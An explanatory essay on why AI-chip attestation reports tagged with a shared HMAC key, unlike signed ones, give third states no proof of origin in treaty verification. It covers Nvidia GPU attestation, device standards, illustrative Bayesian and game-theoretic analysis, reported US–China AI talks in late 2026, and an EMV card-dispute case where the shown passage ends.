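# Why AI chip reports authenticated with a shared key cannot convince third parties, and what could restore their value as evidence

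## What does a shared-key tag on a chip report prove, and to whom?

In AI chip attestation, a processor produces a report about itself, with cryptographic proof of where the report came from. The report may state which chip made it, what software the chip runs or what work the chip has done. Companies that rent cloud computers already use such reports to check a machine before they send it confidential data. Writers on AI governance have also proposed that, if states agree to limit the training of large AI models, they could check each other's compliance using figures reported by the chips that do the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms that might serve such purposes and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering of computation, are also the least mature.

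The host state, H, has the monitored chips on its territory. The inspecting state, I, receives and checks the chips' reports. A third state, T, does neither, but I may later want its support, for instance in a council vote after accusing H of training more than the agreement allows. Whether a report can convince T depends on the kind of proof attached to it. If the proof is made with a secret key that the chip shares with I, it convinces I but not T, because I could have produced it without the chip.

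### Hashes, tags and signatures

A hash function converts a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits. Hash functions have no key, so anyone can compute them, but nobody should be able to find two messages with the same hash. A hash alone does not authenticate a report, because someone who alters the report can hash the altered version.

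A message authentication code (MAC) brings in a secret key that sender and receiver both hold. Bellare and Rogaway, in the chapter *Message Authentication*, define it as three algorithms:

- **Key generation** picks a random key K.
- **Tagging** takes K and a message M and returns a short string, the tag: t = MAC(K, M). Tags usually have between 32 and 128 bits.
- **Verification** takes K, M and a candidate tag t, and returns "accept" or "reject".

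When tagging uses no randomness or stored state, the receiver verifies a tag t by computing MAC(K, M) for the message that arrived and checking whether the result equals t. Anyone who can check a tag this way can therefore also make one.

HMAC is a widely used way of building a MAC out of an ordinary hash function. Its specification, *HMAC: Keyed-Hashing for Message Authentication*, dates from February 1997, and Arm's *PSA Certified Attestation API 2.0.0* still refers to it. With h for the hash function, the formula is

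HMAC(K, M) = h( (K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ h( (K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M ) )

The sign ‖ joins two strings end to end, and ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or. K₀ is the key padded with zeros to the length of the hash function's input block (64 bytes for SHA-256). The constants ipad and opad are the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5c, each repeated to the same length. The inner hash combines the key with the message, and the outer hash combines the key with the result. The outer hash prevents a forgery that the simpler recipe h(K ‖ M) allows with SHA-256 and hash functions of similar design, where an outsider who sees the tag on one message can compute the tag on a longer message that begins with the old one, without learning K.

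A digital signature uses two keys. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Knowing the public key does not help anyone sign. Bellare and Rogaway present signatures as the public-key solution to the authentication problem that MACs solve with a shared key.

### What the security definition covers

Cryptographers define the security of a MAC through a game. The adversary does not get K, but it may ask for tags on messages of its own choosing, one after another, and may let each request depend on the earlier replies. In the end it must output a message and a tag that verification accepts, and the message must be one for which it never requested a tag. Bellare and Rogaway call such a pair a forgery and the whole procedure an adaptive chosen-message attack. In the usual notation, the chance of success of an adversary A is

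Adv(A) = Pr[ VF(K, M, t) = accept, and A never asked for a tag on M ]

where VF is the verification algorithm, K is a random key and (M, t) is A's output. A MAC counts as secure if this probability is negligible for every adversary with realistic computing time and a realistic number of requests. It cannot be exactly zero, because an adversary can always guess; a blind guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

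In most respects the game favours the adversary, who can win without recovering the key and even with a forged message that makes no sense. But Bellare and Rogaway exclude replays, in which the adversary resends an old message with its genuine tag. Designers deal with replays separately, often with a nonce, a fresh number that the verifier chooses for each request and expects in the reply.

But the adversary in this game never holds the key. Bellare and Rogaway write that "only the Sender should be able to" make messages that the receiver will accept. No MAC literally achieves that, since the receiver also has the key K and can compute a valid tag for any message. This does no harm when the two parties only want to keep out intruders, because a receiver gains nothing by fooling itself. But the definition gives no assurance to a third party to whom the receiver later shows the message.

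### A forged report, step by step

Suppose that a chip in H shares a key K with I and with nobody else. At the end of a reporting period I sends the nonce n. The chip composes the message

M₁ = "chip 4471, nonce n, 10,000 hours of training"

and returns it with the tag t₁ = HMAC(K, M₁). I recomputes the tag and finds that it matches. I also knows that it did not write M₁ itself, and the chip is the only other holder of K, so I concludes that the chip wrote M₁. The conclusion is sound. Part of it, however, rests on something only I can know for certain, namely what I has or has not done with its own copy of the key.

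Now I composes a different message,

M₂ = "chip 4471, nonce n, 90,000 hours of training"

and computes t₂ = HMAC(K, M₂), which takes a tiny fraction of a second. I brings M₂ and t₂ to T. At first T can do nothing with them, as it has no key. So I hands over K as well, T recomputes the tag, and the tag matches. T has now learnt that whoever made t₂ held K. The chip held K, and so did I.

H may have kept a copy of M₁ and t₁ as they left the chip, and may show them to T. That tag matches too. H will claim that I forged the higher figure, and I can reply that H extracted the key from its chip and forged the lower one. Both tags are valid under either account, so T cannot determine which account is true by any computation on the tags.

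Extra fields in the message do not help, because I can fill in any nonce, counter reading or time stamp before it computes the tag. T also has no independent grounds for thinking that K is the right key. I could invent a key, compute tags under it and give everything to T, and T would not notice unless H or the chip's maker confirmed which key the chip holds.

The same weakness hurts an honest inspector. If the chip does report 90,000 hours, I cannot prove to a third party that the report is genuine, and H can deny it with little risk.

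### The general argument

This problem affects any scheme, not only HMAC, in which the verifier can use what it already holds to produce proofs with the same probability distribution as genuine ones. Any test that a third party T applies will accept genuine and verifier-made proofs equally often, so the result gives T no information about which kind it received. With HMAC, the two are identical, because there is only one valid tag for a given key K and message M, and the chip and the verifier would compute the same bits.

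Anything the verifier can produce alone therefore gives an outsider no proof of who produced it. T may still have other reasons to believe I, but the tag does not add to them.

A signature changes the outcome. The chip holds a private key, while I, T and everyone else hold the public one, so T can check a report without obtaining a secret from anyone. A signature scheme is secure only if an adversary who has the public key, and signatures on any messages it requests, still cannot sign a new message. I has nothing more than that adversary, so a secure scheme prevents I from forging a signed "90,000 hours".

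| | Tag, key shared by chip and I | Signature, private key in the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | The chip and I | The chip |
| Who can check it | Anyone with K, who can then make tags too | Anyone with the public key |
| What I learns from it | The chip made the report | The chip made the report |
| What T learns from it | The chip or I made the report | The chip made the report |

The last two rows involve three distinct properties. *Origin authentication* means that the recipient can be sure who made a message, and a MAC gives I exactly this. *Non-repudiation* means that someone can prove a message's origin to an outsider even if the sender denies it. *Transferable evidence* is evidence that the recipient can pass on to others and that will convince them too.

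A signature normally provides all three properties, but a report can have non-repudiation without transferability. Suppose H and I register the chip's public key with an agreed arbiter and show it to nobody else. If H denies a report, the arbiter can settle the dispute, so the report has non-repudiation before that arbiter. But T cannot verify the same report, because T has no authentic copy of the public key.

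A signature is also weaker evidence if it doesn't identify the individual processor that signed. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes EPID, a scheme Intel designed for its SGX processors, in which the verifier checks a signature against the public key of a whole group of processors. I could pass such a signature to T, but it would show only that some processor in the group had signed. If I owned processors in the same group, T could not rule out that one of them had made the report.

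### How AI chips authenticate now

Chip designers already use MACs and signatures for different audiences. Ménétrey and colleagues distinguish local attestation, in which one protected program proves its identity to another on the same machine, from remote attestation, which is meant for a distant party. Local attestation usually relies on a MAC. For remote attestation in SGX, a special program on the processor signs the report with a private key specific to the device.

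Nvidia's data-centre GPUs sign their reports as well. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the process by studying the open-source part of the driver and piecing together scattered documents, since Nvidia keeps much of the design secret. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Each GPU carries a unique Device Identity Key in fuses on the silicon, and an Nvidia certificate authority signs a certificate for it.
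2. At start-up the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements (hashes) of its firmware and derives a second key pair, the attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for that pair.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It substitutes its own stored copy of the root, so that a compromised driver cannot slip in a false one, and asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.
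4. The GPU delivers a report with 64 measurement records, signed with the private attestation key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's verification software returns. It has separate entries for the report's signature, the certificate chain, the chain's revocation status, the nonce and the measurements, and a report can fail on any of them.

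Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100's Hopper, also sign their reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a signed measurement that chains to the manufacturer's root of trust, so that a remote party can verify it. Parties other than Nvidia can do this. Intel (2026) documents its own service for checking reports from Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs, and in principle a third state could run a similar one. Nvidia's networking devices also use signatures. The command list that NVIDIA (2025) publishes for them covers certificates, challenges and measurements, with elliptic-curve keys, and does not include a shared-key exchange.

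Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that many rented accelerators give ordinary tenants no access to the vendor's attestation. This limits who can get the reports but doesn't affect how the chips authenticate.

These systems do use shared keys internally. The driver and the GPU negotiate a master secret and derive session keys from it, including HMAC keys that protect commands sent from the CPU to the GPU. The tags protect only that link and are not used in the report to outsiders. But the word "signed" can mislead, because Gu and colleagues write that the CPU side can have commands "signed using an HMAC session key". If a treaty required only "signed" reports and didn't define the word, the reports might carry tags instead of signatures.

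### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular private key on a particular message. It does not show that the message is true, which is harder to establish for a training limit. Current reports cover the device's identity, firmware and settings. None of the documented fields counts hours of training, so the figures of 10,000 and 90,000 assume a chip that nobody has built yet. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment.

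The H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, memory accesses and power use, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a meter. Ansari considers this option the weakest against an adversary, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. If H can reset or slow a counter, the chip will put a valid signature on a wrong number.

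An honest host can also fail a check. NVIDIA has issued an advisory about Hopper GPUs whose hardware measurements changed after a legitimate repair permanently shut down faulty memory channels. Older drivers did not recognise the change, so attestation failed without any tampering. An inspector that treated each failed check as a violation would have accused innocent operators.

The private key is another weak point, because H could sign any figure it liked if it opened a chip and read the key out. According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model for these GPUs excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe its internal connections, because such attacks are highly impractical. That may be reasonable for a dishonest cloud administrator, but a state that keeps the chips in its own buildings for years and has laboratories to examine them is a much stronger opponent. Ansari agrees and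 argues that, since absolute protection is out of reach, the right standard against states is hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspection.

Because the signing key could be stolen, H can also dismiss a signed report of 90,000 hours by saying that I must have stolen the key. This excuse is far weaker than the one H has with a MAC, because I would have had to break into a chip on foreign soil to get the signing key, whereas to forge a MAC, I would only have to use a key that it rightfully holds.

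T also has to trust whoever issues the certificates. An authority that certifies genuine device keys could also certify a key pair it generated itself, making a report from a nonexistent chip look genuine. H and T will both have reason to worry if the chip's manufacturer is subject to the laws of the inspecting state.

Finally, a signature identifies a key but does not establish where or when the chip signed. I may own GPUs of the same model, so T needs a reliable record of which certificates belong to chips in H. The software certificate that Alpay and Alpay propose ties its measurements to a coarse location through public network landmarks, which suggests one way to establish where a chip is. The nonce lets I confirm that a report is fresh, because I picked the number shortly before. T did not pick it, so T can conclude much less about the date.

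Tagged reports have all these difficulties and one more, which is that the inspector can forge them without a break-in or special equipment.

### Where device standards allow shared keys

Several standards for computer components permit authentication with a shared key. The most relevant to GPUs is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), published by the industry association DMTF, which a computer's components use to identify themselves to one another. DMTF's *SPDM 1.1* (2020), a set of slides on the version then in preparation, describes two ways to open a protected session. The first combines digital signatures with a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over an open line. In the second, both ends already share a secret. They exchange fresh data, derive session keys from the data and the secret, and use MACs to confirm the result to each other.

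The second method, called the pre-shared key option, is attractive because a device can implement it with HMAC and a safe place for one secret, without public-key arithmetic. DMTF's examples of suitable devices include built-in webcams and fingerprint readers, but also network cards, CPUs and GPUs. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), version 1.4.0, still provides for the option, alongside signed measurements. If a device reported its measurements unsigned, protected only by the session keys, the report would convince only the other party to the session.

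In Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA), a family of security specifications for chip and device makers, a MAC can protect the attestation report itself. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, by Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, specifies a report that contains a nonce, an identifier for the device's attestation key, the device's life-cycle stage and a hash of each piece of software the device has loaded. The appendix has sample tokens, one with a signature and one with a MAC. The text also mentions a "hypothetical profile using only COSE_Mac0", a standard wrapper for a message with its tag. The document is informational, not an internet standard. The MAC form also looks tentative in practice. Trusted Firmware, the project behind the open-source reference code, has a design for attestation with a symmetric key but describes its COSE_Mac0 code as a proof-of-concept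 prototype.

The Trusted Computing Group, another industry body, has a symmetric form of device identity for hardware too simple for public-key operations. The checking side needs a key derived from the same device secret, which puts it in the position of I in the example. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the company's BlueField-3 network processor instead follows the Group's certificate-based draft and signs its measurements with a private key.

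None of these documents describes an AI accelerator that authenticates its outside reports with a MAC alone. The GPUs that matter most for AI training sign their reports, and DMTF's mention of GPUs shows only what the protocol permits and doesn't refer to an actual product. An AI chip that can only tag its reports is a hypothetical fallback, which designers might choose to save money, or in a hurry if quantum computers broke today's signature schemes before chips could make hash-based signatures.

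## What does a treaty between rival states lose if the inspector can forge reports?

Suppose H and the inspector, I, have adopted that fallback. H has promised to keep each monitored chip below 50,000 hours of training, and the chips send tagged reports of their hours to the inspector. T will act against H only if it believes that H broke the promise. Because the inspector can write reports in a chip's name, this agreement can fail in several ways that signed reports would largely prevent.

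I can fabricate a violation, perhaps to leave the agreement and blame H, or to win T's support for sanctions that I had already planned. Forging the report takes almost no effort, though other evidence may contradict it. For example, a data centre that drew little power all year cannot have trained models on the scale I alleges, but T needs its own access to the power readings to notice this.

The host can commit a real violation and call the true report a fabrication. An innocent host would issue the same denial, so a third party learns nothing from it. The host knows this before it decides whether to cheat. Even if the chips detect the violation and the inspector is certain of it, the host can expect that nobody except the inspector will act.

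An innocent H can't clear itself without I's help. H may have a copy of the genuine report of 10,000 hours, but T needs the key K to check the tag. I can withhold K, claim to have destroyed it, or supply a different key under which the tag fails. I can also claim that no report arrived, which may be a serious accusation in itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure, or presume that the uncooperative state is hiding something worse. If the report were signed, H could clear itself just by publishing it.

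The inspector's allies must also take its word. The inspector could give them the shared key so that they can check the tags themselves, but then each ally could forge reports too, and the inspected state could accuse any of them of doing so. An ally that joins sanctions because of a tagged report is relying on the inspector's honesty, just as it would if the report had no tag.

### Who shows the report

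A third party can sometimes learn more from how a report reached it than from the report's authentication tag. A valid tag shows that someone who held the shared key made it. If the inspector presents the report, it is one of the two parties that could have made the tag. If the presenter never held the key, the third party can at least rule out that the presenter invented the report, so the same tag is stronger evidence.

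If H cannot read K out of its own chip, H's copy of the 10,000-hour report should convince T that the chip made the report's tag. Only the inspector could otherwise have made it, and the inspector had no reason to write a report that clears the state it is accusing. T needs the right key to check the tag, however. H and the inspector could prepare for that by agreeing on a hash of K at the start and lodging it with T, which could later hash any key the inspector reveals and compare the two. The inspector could still refuse to reveal K, but T would see the refusal and could hold it against the inspector.

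Or suppose that an engineer at a data centre in H copies a tagged report of 90,000 hours and takes it to T. The engineer may well have a channel for this, since Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six ways of verifying an AI agreement. But the inspector, I, could have written the report and recruited the engineer to deliver it. That would be much harder than computing a tag, because the inspector would need an accomplice who has a real job at the right site and keeps the secret afterwards.

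The advantage disappears if the presenter could have had the key. If H has laboratories that can open the chip, its copy of a favourable report is worth little more than I's copy of an unfavourable one. T should also record when it received each copy, because once I has revealed K to settle a dispute, everyone who has seen the key can make valid tags, and only copies that T received earlier keep their value as evidence.

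### An illustrative calculation

Usually, the inspector itself presents the accusation. How much a third party should believe it depends on how often the inspector would forge one. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that H breaks the limit in 10% of reporting periods, and that the chips detect 80% of violations and never report one that did not happen. The inspector I passes on every true report of a violation, and when it has none, it forges one with probability g.

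If H violates the limit in 100 of 1,000 reporting periods and I receives a true report in 80 of those, I has nothing to show in the other 920 periods. With g = 0.3, it forges a report in 276 of them. Six of these forgeries happen to fall in the 20 periods when H violated the limit undetected. T therefore sees 356 accusations, of which 86 are correct, and should put the chance of a violation in any period with an accusation at about 24%.

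For any prior chance of violation v and detection rate d, Bayes' rule gives

P(violation | report) = ( v·d + v·(1 − d)·g ) / ( v·d + (1 − v·d)·g )

The numerator covers true reports and forgeries that happen to be right, and the denominator covers all reports that T sees. The table gives T's belief for several values of g, with a second column for an agreement that H breaks in only 1% of periods.

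| Chance g that I forges when it has no true report | T's belief, if 10% of periods have violations | T's belief, if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 89% |

For a signature, g can be set to 0.001 for illustration. It is not zero because someone could steal the signing key or use a false certificate. With a tag, no technical barrier keeps g low, so T has to estimate it from how much it trusts I.

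States that understand the cryptography correctly can therefore look at the same tag and reasonably disagree, because they trust I to different degrees. An ally of I that puts g at 0.01 will be 90% sure of the violation. A neutral state that puts g at 0.1 will think a violation about as likely as not, and a friend of H that puts g at 0.5 will give it a 17% chance.

Better chips would barely raise T's belief that H is cheating. If the detection rate rises from 80% to 100% while g stays at 0.3, that belief rises only from 24% to 27%, because most of the accusations T sees are still forgeries. Evidence that inspector I cannot forge helps much more. Suppose T has its own satellite images of the data centre's cooling plant, and what they show is ten times as likely if H is cheating as if it is not. The images alone would raise T's belief from 10% to 53%, and the tagged report would then raise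 it to 76%.

Accusations are also less credible when states mostly keep the agreement, because true accusations become rare while the opportunities to forge remain. At g = 0.01, an accusation is 90% credible if one period in ten has a violation, but only 45% credible if one in a hundred does.

T can learn more from I's silence than from its accusations. When I shows nothing, T's belief in a violation falls from 10% to about 2%, for any g below 1. At g = 0.3, silence divides the odds of a violation by about five, while an accusation multiplies them by less than three. This assumes that I passes on every true report. It might instead withhold one to protect a friend or to save the accusation for a better moment.

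### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

The calculation treats g as fixed, but the inspector would presumably forge more often if T were more inclined to believe it. Economists have studied this kind of interaction in two families of models, which differ in whether the informed party can lie.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses what later writers call cheap talk, in which a sender who knows a fact sends a message about it to a receiver, who then acts. The receiver cannot check the message, and the sender faces no penalty for lying. Their interests differ somewhat, and both know by how much. The paper shows that the sender can then convey only roughly what it knows, and that the message generally becomes less precise as their interests diverge.

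Their standard example fits the chip reports if the units are changed. Suppose T considers every figure from 0 to 100,000 hours equally likely and wants its response to match the true figure, while I wants T to respond as if the figure were 10,000 hours higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between T's response and the response that side wants. If T took exact figures at face value, I would add 10,000 to each one. T would anticipate this and subtract 10,000, which would give I a reason to add more, so T could not learn the exact figure from I's reports.

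Party I can credibly convey at most whether the figure is below or above 30,000 hours. Party T responds to "below" as if the figure were 15,000 and to "above" as if it were 65,000, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true figure is exactly 30,000, party I wants a response of 40,000. That is equally far from 15,000 and 65,000, so party I has no reason to prefer either message. For any other figure, it prefers to send the true message.

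A message that the inspected state used "above 30,000" hours is little use for an agreement with a limit of 50,000, because it leaves a 29% chance that the state complied. If the inspector wanted the third party to overestimate by 25,000 hours or more, nothing the inspector said could inform the third party. An authentication tag doesn't help when the third party cannot tell a genuine tag from one the inspector made, so even a report that gives the exact hours is no better evidence than the inspector's unsupported word.

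In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. They showed that silence becomes incriminating. For example, three hosts might have signed reports of 10,000, 40,000 and 70,000 hours. If all three kept quiet, T would assume the average, 40,000, for each. The host with 10,000 hours does better by publishing. The average for the two silent hosts is then 55,000, so the one with 40,000 publishes too. T can then infer that the remaining host has 70,000.

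Signed reports bring an agreement closer to this second model. H can publish its own figures, and T can draw conclusions if H doesn't. T must know that H has a report to publish, or a host whose chip had failed would look guilty. T must also know how many chips H has, or H could publish only the reports from compliant chips.

With tagged reports, the reasoning fails at the first step if the inspector will not release the key. The host with 10,000 hours cannot prove its figure, so it cannot show that it differs from the host with 70,000. Compliant hosts thus lose a benefit of the agreement, the ability to show others a good record.

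### When the inspector needs to convince only itself

Much of this loss is harmless when two states can enforce their agreement by withdrawing or retaliating. The inspector knows whether it has forged a report. If it hasn't, a tagged report of 90,000 hours convinces it as well as a signed one would, and it can stop complying without anyone's permission. The inspected state knows what its own chips did. Third parties play no part in enforcement, so their doubts do not weaken the deterrent.

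The ability to forge reports also gives the inspector little new power here. If the agreement lets either side leave at short notice, the inspector doesn't need a forged report as a pretext for leaving. In a reciprocal agreement, each state hosts its own chips and inspects the other's, so each gains the ability to forge reports but suffers from the other's ability to do the same.

Shared keys carry risks even in a treaty between two states. The inspector can rely on a report's authentication tag only as long as nobody else has its copy of the key. A third state that wanted the treaty to collapse could steal the key from the inspector's offices and send a false report of a violation. The host state would truthfully deny it, and the inspector could not tell from the tag whether to believe the denial. If reports were signed instead, the inspector would need no secret key to check them, so a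 thief could not forge reports by copying its keys. The thief would have to replace the inspector's stored public keys, and the inspector can guard against that by comparing them with copies elsewhere.

A forged report could also deceive the inspecting state's own government. An agency will hold the key, while the head of government decides whether to withdraw from the treaty. Officials who opposed the treaty could forge a report to influence that decision. The cabinet, like a third party, could not tell from the authentication alone whether the agency had forged the report.

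The two governments may also care about outside opinion. A state that withdraws after a forged accusation is free to act as it chooses, but it may want its allies to blame the other side. Forgeable evidence could trigger retaliation without persuading the public.

Agreements that depend on other states lose much more. In a council vote, the outcome depends on members with different views of the inspector, I. Suppose the prior is 10% and a member will vote for sanctions only if it is at least 75% sure of a violation. Under the formula, that member must put g at about 3% or less. If the council has fifteen members and needs nine votes, as the United Nations Security Council does, nine states must trust the inspector this much. The United States and China can also each veto a Security Council resolution, so neither could lose a vote there on its own violation, however good the evidence. An agreement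 between them that relied on a vote would need a different body.

Joint sanctions also hurt the states that impose them. The states that trade most with H can hurt it most, but they also have the most to lose if the accusation is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a violation is worth 50 to H, that sanctions by I alone would cause H a loss of 30, and that joint sanctions would cause a loss of 100. If the chance of detection is 80% and partners are willing to join, H expects to lose 80 by cheating and is better off complying. If the partners don't believe I, the expected loss falls to 24 and H is better off cheating, even though the chips detect violations as often as before.

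An arbiter who sees only tags cannot tell whether the inspector or the host is telling the truth, so the result of arbitration depends on who has the burden of proof. If the inspector must prove a violation, the host can cheat and win by denying it. Putting the burden on the host instead lets the inspector forge a report and win against a host that complied. The agreement could let the arbiter hold its own evidence or inspect the chips, but the decision would then rest on that evidence or inspection rather than on the tags.

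Negotiators could reduce the loss by using tagged reports only as grounds for requesting an inspection. A report of excessive training could entitle I to request that officials from several states visit the site. Sanctions would follow only from what the officials find or from H's refusal to let them in, so T wouldn't have to trust the tag. H would want a limit on the number of visits, because I could forge reports to gain entry to sensitive buildings. A past training run may also leave little to see by the time the inspectors arrive.

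### Whom recent proposals expect to convince

Proposals for verifying AI agreements differ in how much they cover parties other than the two rivals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as something that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules. To guide readers, they suggest asking how the U.S. and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. They leave enforcement out of scope.

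On that model, a tag can provide much of the assurance needed, since the party that checks the report is also the party that needs to believe it. For some checks, however, Scher and Thiergart propose that a verifier rerun part of a training job in a data centre that all parties trust to keep the code and data secret. They also argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready, which supports using inspections where the chips' reports would not persuade other states.

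Baker and colleagues define verification more broadly, as checking that all parties follow rules they have agreed on. Their working paper, which had not yet gone through formal peer review, describes six layers that would each provide separate evidence:

- security features built into the AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
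- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The authors list as a disadvantage of national intelligence that third parties find it harder to verify. A tagged chip report has the same disadvantage, even though it comes from hardware and looks more objective. T has to trust the inspector who shows it a tagged report, just as it would have to trust an agency that showed it an intercepted message. But a chip's maker can remove the problem by using signatures, while an agency often cannot reveal its sources.

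The working paper also recommends caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Such a rule protects H from an inspector acting alone. But each approving party then needs evidence it can believe, so an agreement with this rule could not rely on tags that only the inspector can vouch for.

The layers could compensate for one another. If power sensors that several states had examined showed heavy use, a tagged report of 90,000 hours would add useful detail. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the hardware layers until research advances substantially, and that the methods involving people could provide some assurance sooner. An early agreement might therefore have little independent evidence to support a tag.

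In *Part III* of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a processor attached to an AI chip that can make checkable claims about what the chip has done and will do. They accept that the first versions may be improvised and may not aim to be trustworthy to every state, but they think such a system would probably be unacceptable for international use in the long term. States would therefore eventually need an international body to set the standard for these devices and oversee their production. National intelligence agencies would look for attempts to get around the system and would probably report them to that body, much as they now do with nuclear weapons technology. Aarne and Petrie assume that retaliation will deter any attack that others can detect.

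An accuser in this system would have to convince the international body, which is in the position of T, as are the states outside the two main rival blocs. For those states, Aarne and Petrie suggest a design in which each bloc supplies its own security processor and the device locks if the two disagree. A state outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as it believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie at least recognise that states other than the inspector will have to believe the result, though whether hardware can serve as such a neutral party is a separate question.

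### The US–China talks in late 2026

China and the United States, the two countries these proposals most often concern, were talking about AI in late 2026, but public accounts describe no agreed way to monitor compliance with a limit. Global Times, in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), quoted China's commerce ministry on 24 September as saying that the first dialogue had taken place within the two countries' trade consultations. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese news outlet UDN's report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

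Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both points in *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

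Even this modest arrangement would need new institutions on both sides. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster Voice of America that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He said they would then need a common threshold for warning each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. In the same report, *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former US official Chris McGuire said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

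A shared key would be enough for such a channel, because Washington needs to know that a warning really came from Beijing but normally doesn't need to prove this to anyone else. A tag's inability to convince third parties would matter only if the two governments later disagreed in public about who had warned whom.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods does not commit either side to let the other check its results. UDN reported that the governments had confirmed their next dialogue for 27 November.

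Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

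There is little evidence of a firm commitment. None of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, the Czech news site Centrum.cz reported in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article reported that no rules had appeared, nor any way to check them. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

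Chip reports would be of little help with this promise, because a count of training hours, signed or tagged, cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. The reports would matter if the talks moved on to limits on training, but the two governments had announced none.

The chips may also change before then. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 processors it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own. If that continues, an agreement could not rely only on the keys and certificates in Nvidia's products, because it would also have to cover processors designed in China. Negotiators would have to decide how those chips authenticate their reports and whom the reports need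 to convince.

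## Does evidence lose its force when its presenter could have forged it?

A bank is in the inspector's position when a customer disputes a card payment. A chip card authenticates the payment with a MAC, which the bank that issued the card can also compute. The bank may therefore present a court with evidence it could have forged. Courts still hear such cases and sometimes decide them in the bank's favour.

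### Disputed card payments

Most chip cards follow a standard called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, the companies that designed it. A cash withdrawal runs roughly as follows:

1. The cash machine sends the details of the withdrawal to the chip. The chip computes a tag on them with a secret key. EMV's name for this tag is the authorisation request cryptogram.
2. The machine forwards the tag and the encrypted PIN to the bank.
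3. The bank derives the card's key from a master key, checks the tag and the PIN, and replies with its decision and a cryptogram of its own.
4. The chip checks the reply and produces a final tag, which completes the transaction.

In Job v Halifax, decided by a county court in Nottingham in June 2009, Alain Job sued his bank for £2,100 that had left his account in eight withdrawals in early 2006. He said his card had never left his possession and he had told nobody the PIN. Halifax had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that someone had used the real card with the correct PIN.

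The court never saw the tags, because Halifax had destroyed them after 180 days, although the dispute had already begun. The bank relied instead on printouts from its transaction log. Even if Halifax had kept the tags, the court would have needed the bank's help to check one, and could not have told an original from one that the bank had computed for the trial. The bank's witness said that Halifax did not store the card's key and had no method of generating it, but the judge's account of the evidence indicates that the bank could have written software to do so.

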